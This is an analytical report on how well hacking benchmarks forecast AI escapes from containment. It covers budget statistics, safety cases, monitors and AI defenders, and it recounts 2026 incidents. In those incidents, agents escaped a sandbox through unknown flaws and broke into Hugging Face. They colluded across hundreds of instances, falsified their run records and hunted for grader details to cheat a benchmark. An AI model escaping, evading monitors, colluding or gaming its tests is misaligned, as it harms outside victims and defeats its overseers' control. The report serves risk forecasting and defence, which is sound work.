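A tester with 50 million tokens can spend them on a single attempt or on 25 attempts of two million each. In AISI's example, short attempts look like a bargain. At a 5 percent success rate, two-million-token attempts use 40 million tokens per success, while 50-million-token attempts with a 30 percent success rate use 167 million. (Both figures assume that every attempt uses its full budget.)

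But those rates are averages over many tasks, and the model may be solving the same easy tasks repeatedly in its short attempts. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that the number of tokens a model needs for a particular task stays within a fairly narrow range. If a task takes about 20 million tokens, all 25 short attempts will probably fail, while one long attempt has a good chance of succeeding.

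Longer runs have diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four AI agents with the much simpler strategy of starting afresh each time and keeping the best result. Beyond a certain length, which varied between agents and tasks, continuing a session brought no more improvement than fresh attempts would have. Several long runs may therefore be the best use of a very large token budget, and a test of one long run can understate what a model would achieve with the same tokens split across several.

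Full tests at these budgets are expensive, so testers would like to predict the results from cheaper runs. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs of up to a million tokens, but they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would be able to solve. Forecasters need that prediction to estimate when a model will manage a particular kind of escape.

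### Giving up, refusing and holding back

A larger budget doesn't help a model that stops early. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped before its tokens ran out in 92.3 percent of its failed attempts and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 80 percent, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Marchand and colleagues checked some kinds of behaviour in only one attempt per task, so these percentages may come from few attempts. For example, 12 of 13 failed attempts would be 92.3 percent. Even so, the difference between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 is too large to be chance.

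Opus 4.5's failures show what it couldn't do with 2.5 million tokens, but most of GPT-5.2's failures don't, and its score might have been much higher if the software had told it to continue. In their main experiment, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues followed each answer with a message inviting the model to improve it or try a different approach. Scores rose by 6 to 17 percentage points from the first answer to the best one. On a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't.

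Refusals also lower scores. Language that looked like a refusal appeared in about 41 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts, nearly as often as in GPT-5.2's, while Claude models hardly ever refused. Some models refused at one point and later solved the task, so not every refusal meant a lost success. Refusals are also a poor guide to what a model will do if it comes across a way to escape during other work, when nobody has asked it to hack anything.

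A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A score alone can't distinguish this from a lack of skill. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Early stopping and refusals, which are visible in the records, can explain many of the low scores on SandboxEscapeBench, so there is no need to assume sandbagging there.

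### What zero successes establish

Even if a model tries as hard as it can, a handful of failures doesn't prove much. If its chance of success is p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate compatible with those failures at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
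|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that fails all five of AISI's usual attempts at a task could still have up to a 45 percent chance of succeeding on the next one, at 95 percent confidence. When a large number of attempts all fail, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that a model escapes less than once in a million attempts would therefore take about three million attempts without an escape. If a developer sees no escapes in 1,000 test runs, the same model in the same containment could still escape about 3,000 times in a million runs.

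Combining several tasks doesn't solve the problem. Opus 4.5's 25 failures on the five hardest SandboxEscapeBench tasks put an upper bound only on its average success rate across those tasks. It could still have had a 45 percent chance on one task and none on the other four, and someone trying to contain the model needs to know about that one task.

The formula also assumes that each attempt starts from scratch, as it does in these tests. Suppose an escape takes five steps, a model gets each step right half the time, and one mistake ends the attempt. A single attempt succeeds about 3 percent of the time, and ten independent attempts give a 27 percent chance of at least one success. If each attempt can instead start where the last one stopped, a model with the same skill has a 91 percent chance of finishing within ten attempts.

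Real attempts can share progress in this way if models pass discoveries to one another, as the winning team's models did at BSidesSF and separate agents did in July 2026. Failures can be useful too, because a record of what didn't work can keep the next attempt from repeating it. Five failures in separate, freshly reset sandboxes are therefore weak evidence that five agents sharing a workspace would also fail.

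### The argument from inability

Developers often release a model on the grounds that it isn't capable of serious harm. This is an inability argument, which holds that the model couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out this reasoning in full for hacking. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them.

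Under the template, the developer first identifies the easiest ways a model could help someone do serious harm, such as helping a non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice could. The developer then chooses CTF tasks to stand in for the skills involved and tests the model on them. If the model doesn't give the non-expert an apprentice's ability on those tasks, the developer concludes that it poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. For new kinds of attack, the developer relies on monitoring after release and revises the safety case if one appears.

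The template covers misuse by people, and Goemans and colleagues treat loss of control over a model as a separate subject. A developer could still use the same kind of argument to claim that a model can't escape, and would need the same premises.

The budget studies most weaken the premise that testing brings out everything a model can do. It was more reasonable in 2024, when, according to AISI, many models levelled off quickly and extra tokens rarely changed the result. The template requires evidence that testers avoided sandbagging and poor elicitation, but a test that followed the normal practice of its time could have met that requirement with a budget that now looks far too small.

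Starting with the easiest cases is also less helpful than it was, because the best models can already get out of containers with known weaknesses. The developer would have to argue that the model can't find and exploit an unknown flaw, which few benchmarks test. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a model that fails one task may still pass another that seems harder.

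CTF tasks remain an uncertain substitute for real attacks. In the ARTEMIS trial, two agents with similar Cybench scores performed very differently on a university network. Monitoring after release comes too late for a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Testers would therefore need strong containment in place before the test results could show whether the model requires it.

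AISI expected some of this. Its November 2024 summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, states that as models approach dangerous thresholds, "our confidence in this inability argument should decrease", but considers the argument good for models with low enough capabilities. That still seems right, provided that testers look at how scores change as the budget grows. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on "The Last Ones" long before it could finish, which is much better evidence of inability than one low score at a small budget. AISI now plans to check whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing before treating a budget as large enough.

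Evaluators already combine test results with other evidence. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated the model's time horizon six months ahead on aggressive assumptions, read the model's written reasoning, and relied on what OpenAI told it about training and elicitation. It judged that further development would pose low risk of the kinds it studied if trends held, but acknowledged that it couldn't rule out a significant break in the trend. A few months later, the April 2026 models broke significantly from the trend in AISI's hacking data.

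### Company thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes OpenAI's "High" threshold as the ability to develop working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. Irregular says the leading companies have settled on similar thresholds.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a new model as High for hacking for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex did well on individual tasks but completed none of the multi-step attacks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular explains that early warning signs in test results, called "canary" thresholds, can trigger the High classification.

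The company acts before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, which is close to the reverse of an inability argument. This is the safer way to use benchmark scores because they rise so much with the budget. A developer that waited for successes on CyScenarioBench would have relied on scores of zero, which a larger budget might have raised.

The thresholds don't specify how many tokens a model should get in the test. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown argued that companies' frameworks should account for realistic use with very large budgets. *The Inference Gap* goes further and argues that company policies and the EU's AI Act assume that training mostly determines what a model can do. A developer could then train a model that stays below a threshold and use large budgets to push its performance above it. This criticism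 applies less to a threshold like OpenAI's, which is based on what a model can do rather than how much computing power was used to train it, but OpenAI still has to choose a budget for its tests.

A High classification also doesn't measure escape ability. Remote exploits attack a system from outside, whereas a model in a sandbox can already run commands on the machine it would have to break out of. A model below the threshold could still escape a weak container. GPT-5 did so in half of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, months before OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking.

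## What do tests without defenders leave out?

Most hacking scores come from tests in which nobody tries to detect or stop the model. These tests show whether a model can break in or out, but not whether anyone would catch it. The few tests with defences suggest that defences can slow an attack or stop it completely, though results differ widely between networks.

### No penalty for being noticed

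In the village-library example, a model could send the website 50,000 requests in a minute before it found the note, and the grading program would still record a 1. On a real website with a basic alarm, someone would probably have blocked the account. CTF tasks generally give full marks for the flag, no matter how easy the model's activity is to detect.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) first two cyber ranges had no defenders and no penalties for actions that would set off security alerts. For this reason, AISI wrote in April 2026 that it couldn't say for sure whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for suspicious activity) and people or software responding to incidents as they happen. When AISI tested open-weight models that summer, its ranges still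 had no active defenders or penalties for alerts.

Zero Energy, the harder range that two OpenAI models have since solved, implements part of that plan. It ran automated endpoint protection, but no security team watched the network and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, which didn't work well on the simulated machines. But the network also lacked real users and the old equipment that companies accumulate, both of which often give attackers an opening. The results show that models can beat strong fixed controls, but not how they would do against people who investigate an alert and change the network in response.

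Marchand and colleagues deliberately left monitoring out of SandboxEscapeBench to measure a model's ability separately from the defences around it. This is reasonable, because otherwise a change in the monitor would look like a change in the model. But undefended tests can make models look clumsier than they are. A model has no reason to be quiet when being detected has no consequences, so noisy behaviour in these tests is poor evidence that it couldn't be stealthy.

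### Getting out, going unnoticed and staying out

A forecast of escape could refer to any of three outcomes. The model may get out, whether or not anyone notices. It may get out without anyone detecting the escape while it is happening. Or it may keep its access even after people discover the escape and try to end it.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has separate stages for defenders to detect an incident, respond to it and recover from it. Shutting down the unwanted activity is part of the response, while checking and strengthening the containment is part of recovery. An operator could be good at one stage and bad at another.

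Nearly all published scores are evidence only of whether an AI can get out. A few tests of evasion or live monitoring give evidence of whether it can go unnoticed, but hardly any test measures whether it can stay out after being discovered. The closest evidence comes from matches between AI attackers and AI defenders, in which a defender can remove an attacker that has already got in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets out in 60 percent of attempts, that a monitor misses 30 percent of those escapes, and that the model keeps its access in 10 percent of the cases the monitor catches. The model then gets out unnoticed in 18 percent of attempts and stays out after discovery in about 4 percent. If its hacking improved until it got out every time but its stealth stayed the same, those figures would rise only to 30 and 7 percent, and further progress in hacking wouldn't raise them.

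Some evidence suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other attack skills. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges in three groups. Average success rose from 94 to 100 percent in attacking simulated networks and from 85 to 100 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion. Between the same two models, success on Irregular's long attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent.

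This is a small set of tasks and only one pair of models, so it can't establish a trend. GPT-6 Astra never solved two of the 22 challenges, and both must have been evasion tasks, since it succeeded every time in the other groups. Two very hard tasks could keep the average low for several generations of models and then both be solved at about the same time.

### Many attempts under a monitor

Monitoring matters most when a model needs many attempts. Suppose a model has a chance p of escaping on each attempt. After each failure, there is a chance d that someone notices and stops the model for good. If nothing else limits the number of attempts, then

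chance of eventually getting out = p ÷ (p + d − pd).

The table uses a p of 3 percent.

| Chance that someone notices a failed attempt | Chance of eventually getting out |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 100% | 3% |

A monitor that catches only one failure in ten would still prevent about three quarters of the escapes. Some failures, such as a crashed sandbox, are also easy to detect.

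The formula overstates how much defenders help, because it assumes that they act on every alert and that stopping one run ends the danger. An alert at one company doesn't stop attempts at another, so monitoring protects a particular system more than it delays the first escape from any system.

### Results with defences in place

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) was an early test with defences. It had three tasks in which a known flaw lay behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests to a website. The firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses, so a model had to find a new way past them. Seven models had five attempts at each task, and none succeeded.

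Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that models couldn't yet defeat standard defences, but three tasks are weak evidence for that. Their best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, solved only seven of the 17 tasks that had a single flaw and no firewall. At that rate, it would have failed all three defended tasks about one time in five even if the firewalls had made no difference. The models are also very old now. The tasks tested whether a model could get past a barrier, with no penalty for being noticed. The score depended only on the flag, so a blocked request just used up one of the model's 150 steps.

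*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (April 2026) put AI defenders on the same networks as AI attackers. Depending on the test, the attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them. On a simulated military network of about 15 machines, a defender running Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker off every machine. On a simulated business network, the same defender failed to stop the attack, but the attacker took three times as long and captured 45 percent fewer machines. A smaller defending model noticed the attacker on the business network in about 20 minutes, ten times faster than Opus 4.6.

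A follow-up in June suggests that the network matters more than the defender. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 experiments with Opus 4.6 as the attacker, ten on a business network and ten on a military one. The defender had a 30-minute head start, and each experiment lasted about six hours. The attacker compromised the business network all ten times, capturing two to 12 machines. It failed all ten times on the military network, where it was contained or got stuck. The outcome didn't depend on which of two models was defending, or on which real hacking group the attacker was told to imitate.

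The attackers failed in all ten runs, but they might have failed without defenders too. Balassone and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade range completely, compared with four hours for a business one. If the June network was similarly hard, five and a half hours may have been too short even with no defender. The team argues that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of workable options and were repeating themselves well before the end. A run on the same network with the same time limit and no defender would have shown whether the defenders made the difference.

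The military result also comes from a single network. Ten runs on it are weak evidence of how often an AI defender would protect a different network, just as ten attempts at one CTF task are weak evidence of performance on other tasks.

The evidence closest to real conditions comes from AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week exercise on a test copy of AISI's research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The models started with the access of an ordinary researcher. Several found and exploited serious configuration mistakes that AISI hadn't known about, and the most capable reached data they had no permission to see. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced system flagged some of it.

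This attack targeted a working system with real detection, so it is more informative about unnoticed escape than any benchmark score. But AISI gives no detection rate, and it didn't test whether staff would have reacted to the alerts in time. The agents' stated goals also didn't include stealth, so a model trying to hide might have set off fewer alerts. Detection could also become harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

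### Do undefended scores make forecasts too early?

Defences make escape harder, so a forecast based on undefended scores will tend to be too early for a well-defended system. The error is hard to estimate, but if a defender that triples the length of an attack also triples its difficulty in human working time, escape would come 1.6 doublings later, or about seven and a half months at AISI's rate of 4.7 months per doubling. This estimate is rough because the tripling was measured in the AI attacker's time, and nobody timed a human expert.

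By the same method, the gap between a four-hour network and a 48-hour one corresponds to almost 17 months. A forecaster might therefore learn more from the layout of a containment system than from whether an AI is defending it. If a defender reliably contains every attack, as Opus 4.6 did on the military network, its effect can't be expressed in months.

All this assumes that someone is watching, and test environments often get less attention than production systems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then paused its riskiest hacking tests and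 committed to adding real-time monitoring before resuming them. If an institute that specialises in dangerous capabilities had to add such monitoring in the autumn of 2026, many other testers probably lacked it too.

The lack of defenders may therefore be a smaller problem for forecasting escape than for forecasting attacks on companies. An undefended benchmark is a much better model of an experiment's container left running unattended over the weekend than of a bank with a security team on duty all night.

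Detection can also come too late to prevent an escape. If an alarm goes off an hour after a model gets out, the model has had an hour to copy data or damage someone else's systems. Only defences that act before or during an attempt make getting out less likely. Defences that act afterwards can shorten an escape and limit the harm, so good incident response belongs in a forecast of whether a model could stay out, but isn't a reason to forecast a later first escape.

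Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of attack alone also omit the help AI gives defenders. If models improve defence as quickly as attack, benchmark scores could rise steeply while the success rate against real systems stayed the same. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but acknowledge that these are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

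That dependence would make it hard to draw a growth curve from such tests. A model's score would drop if testers brought in a better defender, even though the model hadn't changed. Testers could keep scores comparable by using the same defender every year, but that defender would soon be weaker than the ones new models face in practice.

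## Did forecasts and benchmark results anticipate the escapes of 2026?

By June 2026, published results were good evidence that the best models could break out of a real test environment through an unknown flaw, but they gave little indication of when one would. The forecasts of test scores that can now be checked predicted slower progress than occurred, and using a growth curve to predict escapes could have produced a much larger error.

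### The incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment while attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark where a model must turn a given flaw into a working exploit. The environment had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI, the models found a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, used it to reach the internet, and then got into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the escape to 8 July and the Hugging Face break-in to 11 to 13 July. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

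Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, ending the models' access, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI, which developed the models, didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July, 11 days after they escaped.

About 1,200 agents meant to be separate pooled their work that week, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who investigated the incident with METR.

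In August, a model repeatedly escaped from a virtual machine, partly through unknown flaws, in a test by the security firm Trail of Bits (SC Media, *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*).

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google were different because the test set-ups had left a route to the internet, so the models didn't need to find a flaw in their containment. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. CNN reported similar behaviour by a Meta model in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported the same problem at Google in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

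If all of these incidents counted as escapes, 2026 would seem to strongly confirm the growth curves. Of the unplanned incidents, OpenAI's most clearly tests a forecast about unknown flaws. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, mention two others that might count. The same OpenAI prototype had escaped its sandbox during other tests, and Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model got out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. Kahn and Forlini don't say whether either case involved an unknown flaw.

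### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

The July escape had precursors. On 8 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs received a task it couldn't complete without the internet. It tried to get access and failed. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet use around then. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym took control of an internal system through a previously unknown flaw.

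A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline and blocked the routes it had identified. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

In early July, these records would have been a much better basis for a forecast than any benchmark score. Anyone who had seen them wouldn't have needed to estimate how hard an escape was, because agents had already reached the internet from inside the same research environment. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

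The records also make it harder to say when the first escape happened. OpenAI doesn't describe the flaw that agents used in May as previously unknown, but if it was, the date to compare with a forecast is 26 May at the latest, six weeks before the escape that became public.

The one-day gap in July may not show that patching barely slowed the models down, because the prototype may have had an advantage from its training. OpenAI trained it during the period when agents had unintended access to the internet and to one another, so it may have learned that such routes existed. A benchmark of hacking skill wouldn't measure that knowledge.

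METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of related incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs the companies carried out, but the incidents show that models were already misbehaving in ways that could lead to an escape.

### A warning, or only the end of the scale?

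By May, AISI's suite of hacking tasks had reached its ceiling, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. Mythos Preview had also completed both of AISI's cyber ranges and escaped at least once from every container in SandboxEscapeBench. In June, Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

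Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's disclosure, said that the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict but that the ability wasn't surprising. The attack used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. Models had already found unknown flaws in real products, built exploits from flaws in real software and taken over simulated company networks. Epoch AI pointed out that many of those results also involved combining several exploits.

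*Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by the same writer, adds that the attack didn't require a jump in capability beyond Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If that's right, the prototype's extra ability wasn't essential to the attack.

This argument about ability is reasonable, but it's easier to make in hindsight. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and SandboxEscapeBench's longest takes two, so a perfect score on either would look the same whether an escape needed 15 hours of expert work or 500.

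ExploitGym wasn't saturated. Its paper appeared on 11 May, according to the software developer Simon Willison, with a top score of 17.5 percent. The escape came eight weeks later, sooner than a forecaster would have predicted if they expected models to master the benchmark first.

In April, Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands of severe flaws, which was a more relevant warning. It still left some doubt about escape, because a model in a sandbox might not have the source code. OpenAI's models succeeded without it, and OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured carry over to real systems.

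Together, the results justified treating escape as a real possibility from about April, but nobody could tell from them whether one would happen in July 2026 or in 2027.

Public results also lag behind the models that companies are testing. Growth curves usually plot a model's score against its release date, but a model can escape as soon as it starts running, which may be months before release. OpenAI's prototype would never have appeared on such a curve. Forecasts based on released models will therefore tend to predict the first escape too late, even if the curve is accurate.

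*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) described how precursor abilities, the easier skills expected to appear before a dangerous one, can fail to give evaluators enough warning to add safeguards. The dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test or without the expected precursors. In 2026, several precursors did appear first, but only by weeks or months. The escape then happened during a test of hacking ability, so the test's results would have come too late to prevent it.

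Company thresholds had a similar problem. OpenAI had treated its models as "High" for hacking since February. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the July incident, AI safety experts argued that the models had reached the next level, "critical".

### The 198 unsolved tasks

The agents were failing the benchmark's hardest tasks when they escaped, which is the fact most difficult to reconcile with extrapolating from benchmark results. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

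A forecaster who treated the 198 tasks as a safety margin, expecting a model to solve most of them before it could escape, would have been wrong. That expectation assumes that all hacking tasks fit on one scale of difficulty, with escape through an unknown flaw near the top.

One possible explanation is that many of the 198 tasks are impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the benchmark's tasks can be solved, even with the usual defences switched off. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* notes that OpenAI may have left the defences on, which would make even more tasks impossible.

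The creators' estimate implies that between 269 and 359 tasks are impossible, but OpenAI's models solved all but 198. Either the estimate is too high or some of the 700 solutions used a flaw other than the intended one. In both cases, a large share of the 198 could still be impossible, so the models' failure to solve them may not be evidence of limited skill.

If most of them are, ExploitGym had also nearly reached the end of its scale inside OpenAI, while its best published score was still 17.5 percent. (The 700 tasks are a total for every OpenAI model, so they can't be compared directly with the 120 that GPT-5.5 solved in single attempts of two hours.)

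ExploitGym's rules also made some tasks harder than an escape by requiring the model to use one particular flaw. In the village-library example, a tester might ask the model to get in through a particular window that turns out to be painted shut. A model that failed to open it might still be able to find an unlocked door.

This is a general problem with using a benchmark's hardest tasks to predict escape. Those tasks measure the most difficult thing a model can do, while the difficulty of an escape depends on the easiest way out. *Declare and Justify* (2024) had raised a similar point by asking whether precursor abilities are really necessary for the dangerous abilities they are supposed to precede. Models evidently did not need to be able to solve those 198 tasks in order to escape.

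The unsolved tasks may even have made an escape more likely. They were 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that had solved its task honestly had little reason to look for help, whereas one that was stuck had plenty. (The difference would mean less if OpenAI was mostly running the unsolved tasks that week.)

Two earlier cases fit this explanation. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May couldn't complete its task without internet access, and a configuration error had made the task impossible for the model that tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and many agents presumably fail impossible tasks without attacking anything. But in these cases failure seems to have prompted the models to look for a way out, even though a forecaster would normally find a low score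 reassuring.

### How earlier forecasts did

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on Cybench, the collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. They started from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The best models' ratings had risen in a fairly straight line, which they extended to predict future ratings. They then converted ratings to Cybench scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to results from 17 models.

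A February 2025 forecast put the best published score in January 2026 at 66 percent, and the score for an agent with simple software at 55 percent. It projected that the best score would reach 90 percent in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

Models did better than that. Irregular puts the best score in November 2025 at 82 percent. *Section 3*, a summary of the hacking results in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, released that month. Anthropic tested only 35 of the 40 tasks, but Opus 4.5 would have scored about 78 percent even if it had failed the other five. The 55 percent forecast is harder to check because it applies to a particular agent program with a limit of 50 messages.

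Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 tasks on the first attempt, according to *Section 3*. By that account, the 90 percent mark would have been reached ten months before the predicted date and two months before the start of the interval. Opus 4.6 would have missed the mark on the full benchmark only if it failed nearly all of the five omitted tasks. AI World, a website that covers AI, says instead that Opus 4.6 needed up to 30 tries and that Mythos Preview was the first model to score 100 percent with a single try. Mythos Preview came out in April, so on the least favourable reading, the 90 percent mark was reached at the start of the interval.

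Pimpale and colleagues correctly predicted that scores would rise steeply. They had also warned that their method might be too conservative, because nearly all their data came from models that predated the new reasoning models. But their interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, extended much further after December 2026 than before it, which they interpreted as greater uncertainty about delays than about early results.

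Their checks on past data couldn't have revealed the problem. The method's typical error on earlier models and other benchmarks was 9.5 percentage points, but some of those checks looked only two months ahead. If Irregular's figure is right, the error for January 2026 was at least 16 points.

The predicted wait for 90 percent was 22 months, and the actual wait was about 12. AISI's trend was too slow by a similar factor. The two errors aren't independent, because the same few models caused both.

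| Forecast or trend | Date made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, best Cybench score | February 2025 | 66% in January 2026 | 82% or 89% by November 2025 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 90% on Cybench | February 2025 | December 2026 | Probably February 2026 |
| AISI's trend, which AISI did not offer as a forecast | February 2026 | Horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Roughly every 2.2 months up to April |
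| Cotra, agents capable of a rogue deployment | August 2026 | Likely within six months | Open until the end of February 2027 |

Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, had also commissioned forecasts of results on dangerous-capability tests. Even a perfect forecast of these scores wouldn't give a date for an escape, because a forecaster would still have to decide which score corresponds to one.

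### Testing the arithmetic on a known escape

The July escape allows a rough check of how well that last step would have worked. Suppose a forecaster in February 2026 had started from Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon of 3.2 hours. For the difficulty of an escape, the forecaster might have used the 126 working hours of the median exploit in RAND's study, which excludes the search for the flaw. Going from 3.2 to 126 hours takes 5.3 doublings, or 30 months at Lyptus's rate of 5.7 months per doubling.

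The actual wait was about five months. A faster trend explains only part of the error, because even at the April pace of 2.2 months per doubling, the predicted wait would have been nearly 12 months.

The flaw may have been much easier than RAND's median. At Lyptus's rate, the forecast would have been right if the escape took an expert about six hours. Exploiting an unknown flaw in real software could take as little as that because the agent only needed something that worked once on the system in front of it, while the private group whose exploits RAND studied presumably wanted them to work reliably on many systems.

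The forecast also predicted when one model would have an even chance of success in one attempt, but OpenAI was running large numbers of agents, so the relevant event was at least one success among many attempts. Under METR's success curve, with the slope used in the earlier example, Opus 4.6 already had about a 4 percent chance of completing a 126-hour task. If attempts were independent, 75 of them would have given a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With a constant hazard, the chance per attempt would have been roughly one in a trillion, and no realistic number of attempts would have made a success likely.

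The same horizon and the same estimate of difficulty could therefore have implied that an escape was already likely or that it was practically impossible, depending on the curve. The July escape is some evidence against the prediction that it was practically impossible. It isn't strong support for METR's curve, because the agents shared their discoveries, the prototype was more capable than Opus 4.6, and nobody knows how long the flaw would have taken an expert.

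### What surprised an investigator

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR and two other outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had started several others.

Cotra was surprised by the scale of the agents' cooperation and by the more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged on one message board in less than a week. Some agents also gave up their chance of finishing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. Cotra also hadn't expected the agents to put so much effort into falsifying the records of their own runs.

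The agents' goal was different from the one Cotra had assumed. OpenAI first reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to ExploitGym. The investigators found that within four hours, agents had worked out a general way to cheat on the benchmark. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the program that would grade them, because they expected it to reject flags obtained by cheating.

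These surprises mainly concern the agents' goals and how they worked together, rather than their hacking skill. Exploit benchmarks hardly measure goals or cooperation, since they usually test one agent at a time, so even a perfect forecast of individual agents' hacking skill would not have predicted these surprises.

After the investigation, Cotra wrote that frontier agents would likely be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within six months, meaning a group of agents that keeps running covertly inside an AI company without its permission. This is Cotra's personal judgement, not an extrapolation from a benchmark. It is based partly on how far the July agents had gone beyond the cheating known six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent altering a test or reading an answer file. Two points in time are a weak basis for estimating a rate. Cotra's claim is also about capability,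 so the absence of a known rogue deployment by the end of February 2027 wouldn't disprove it.
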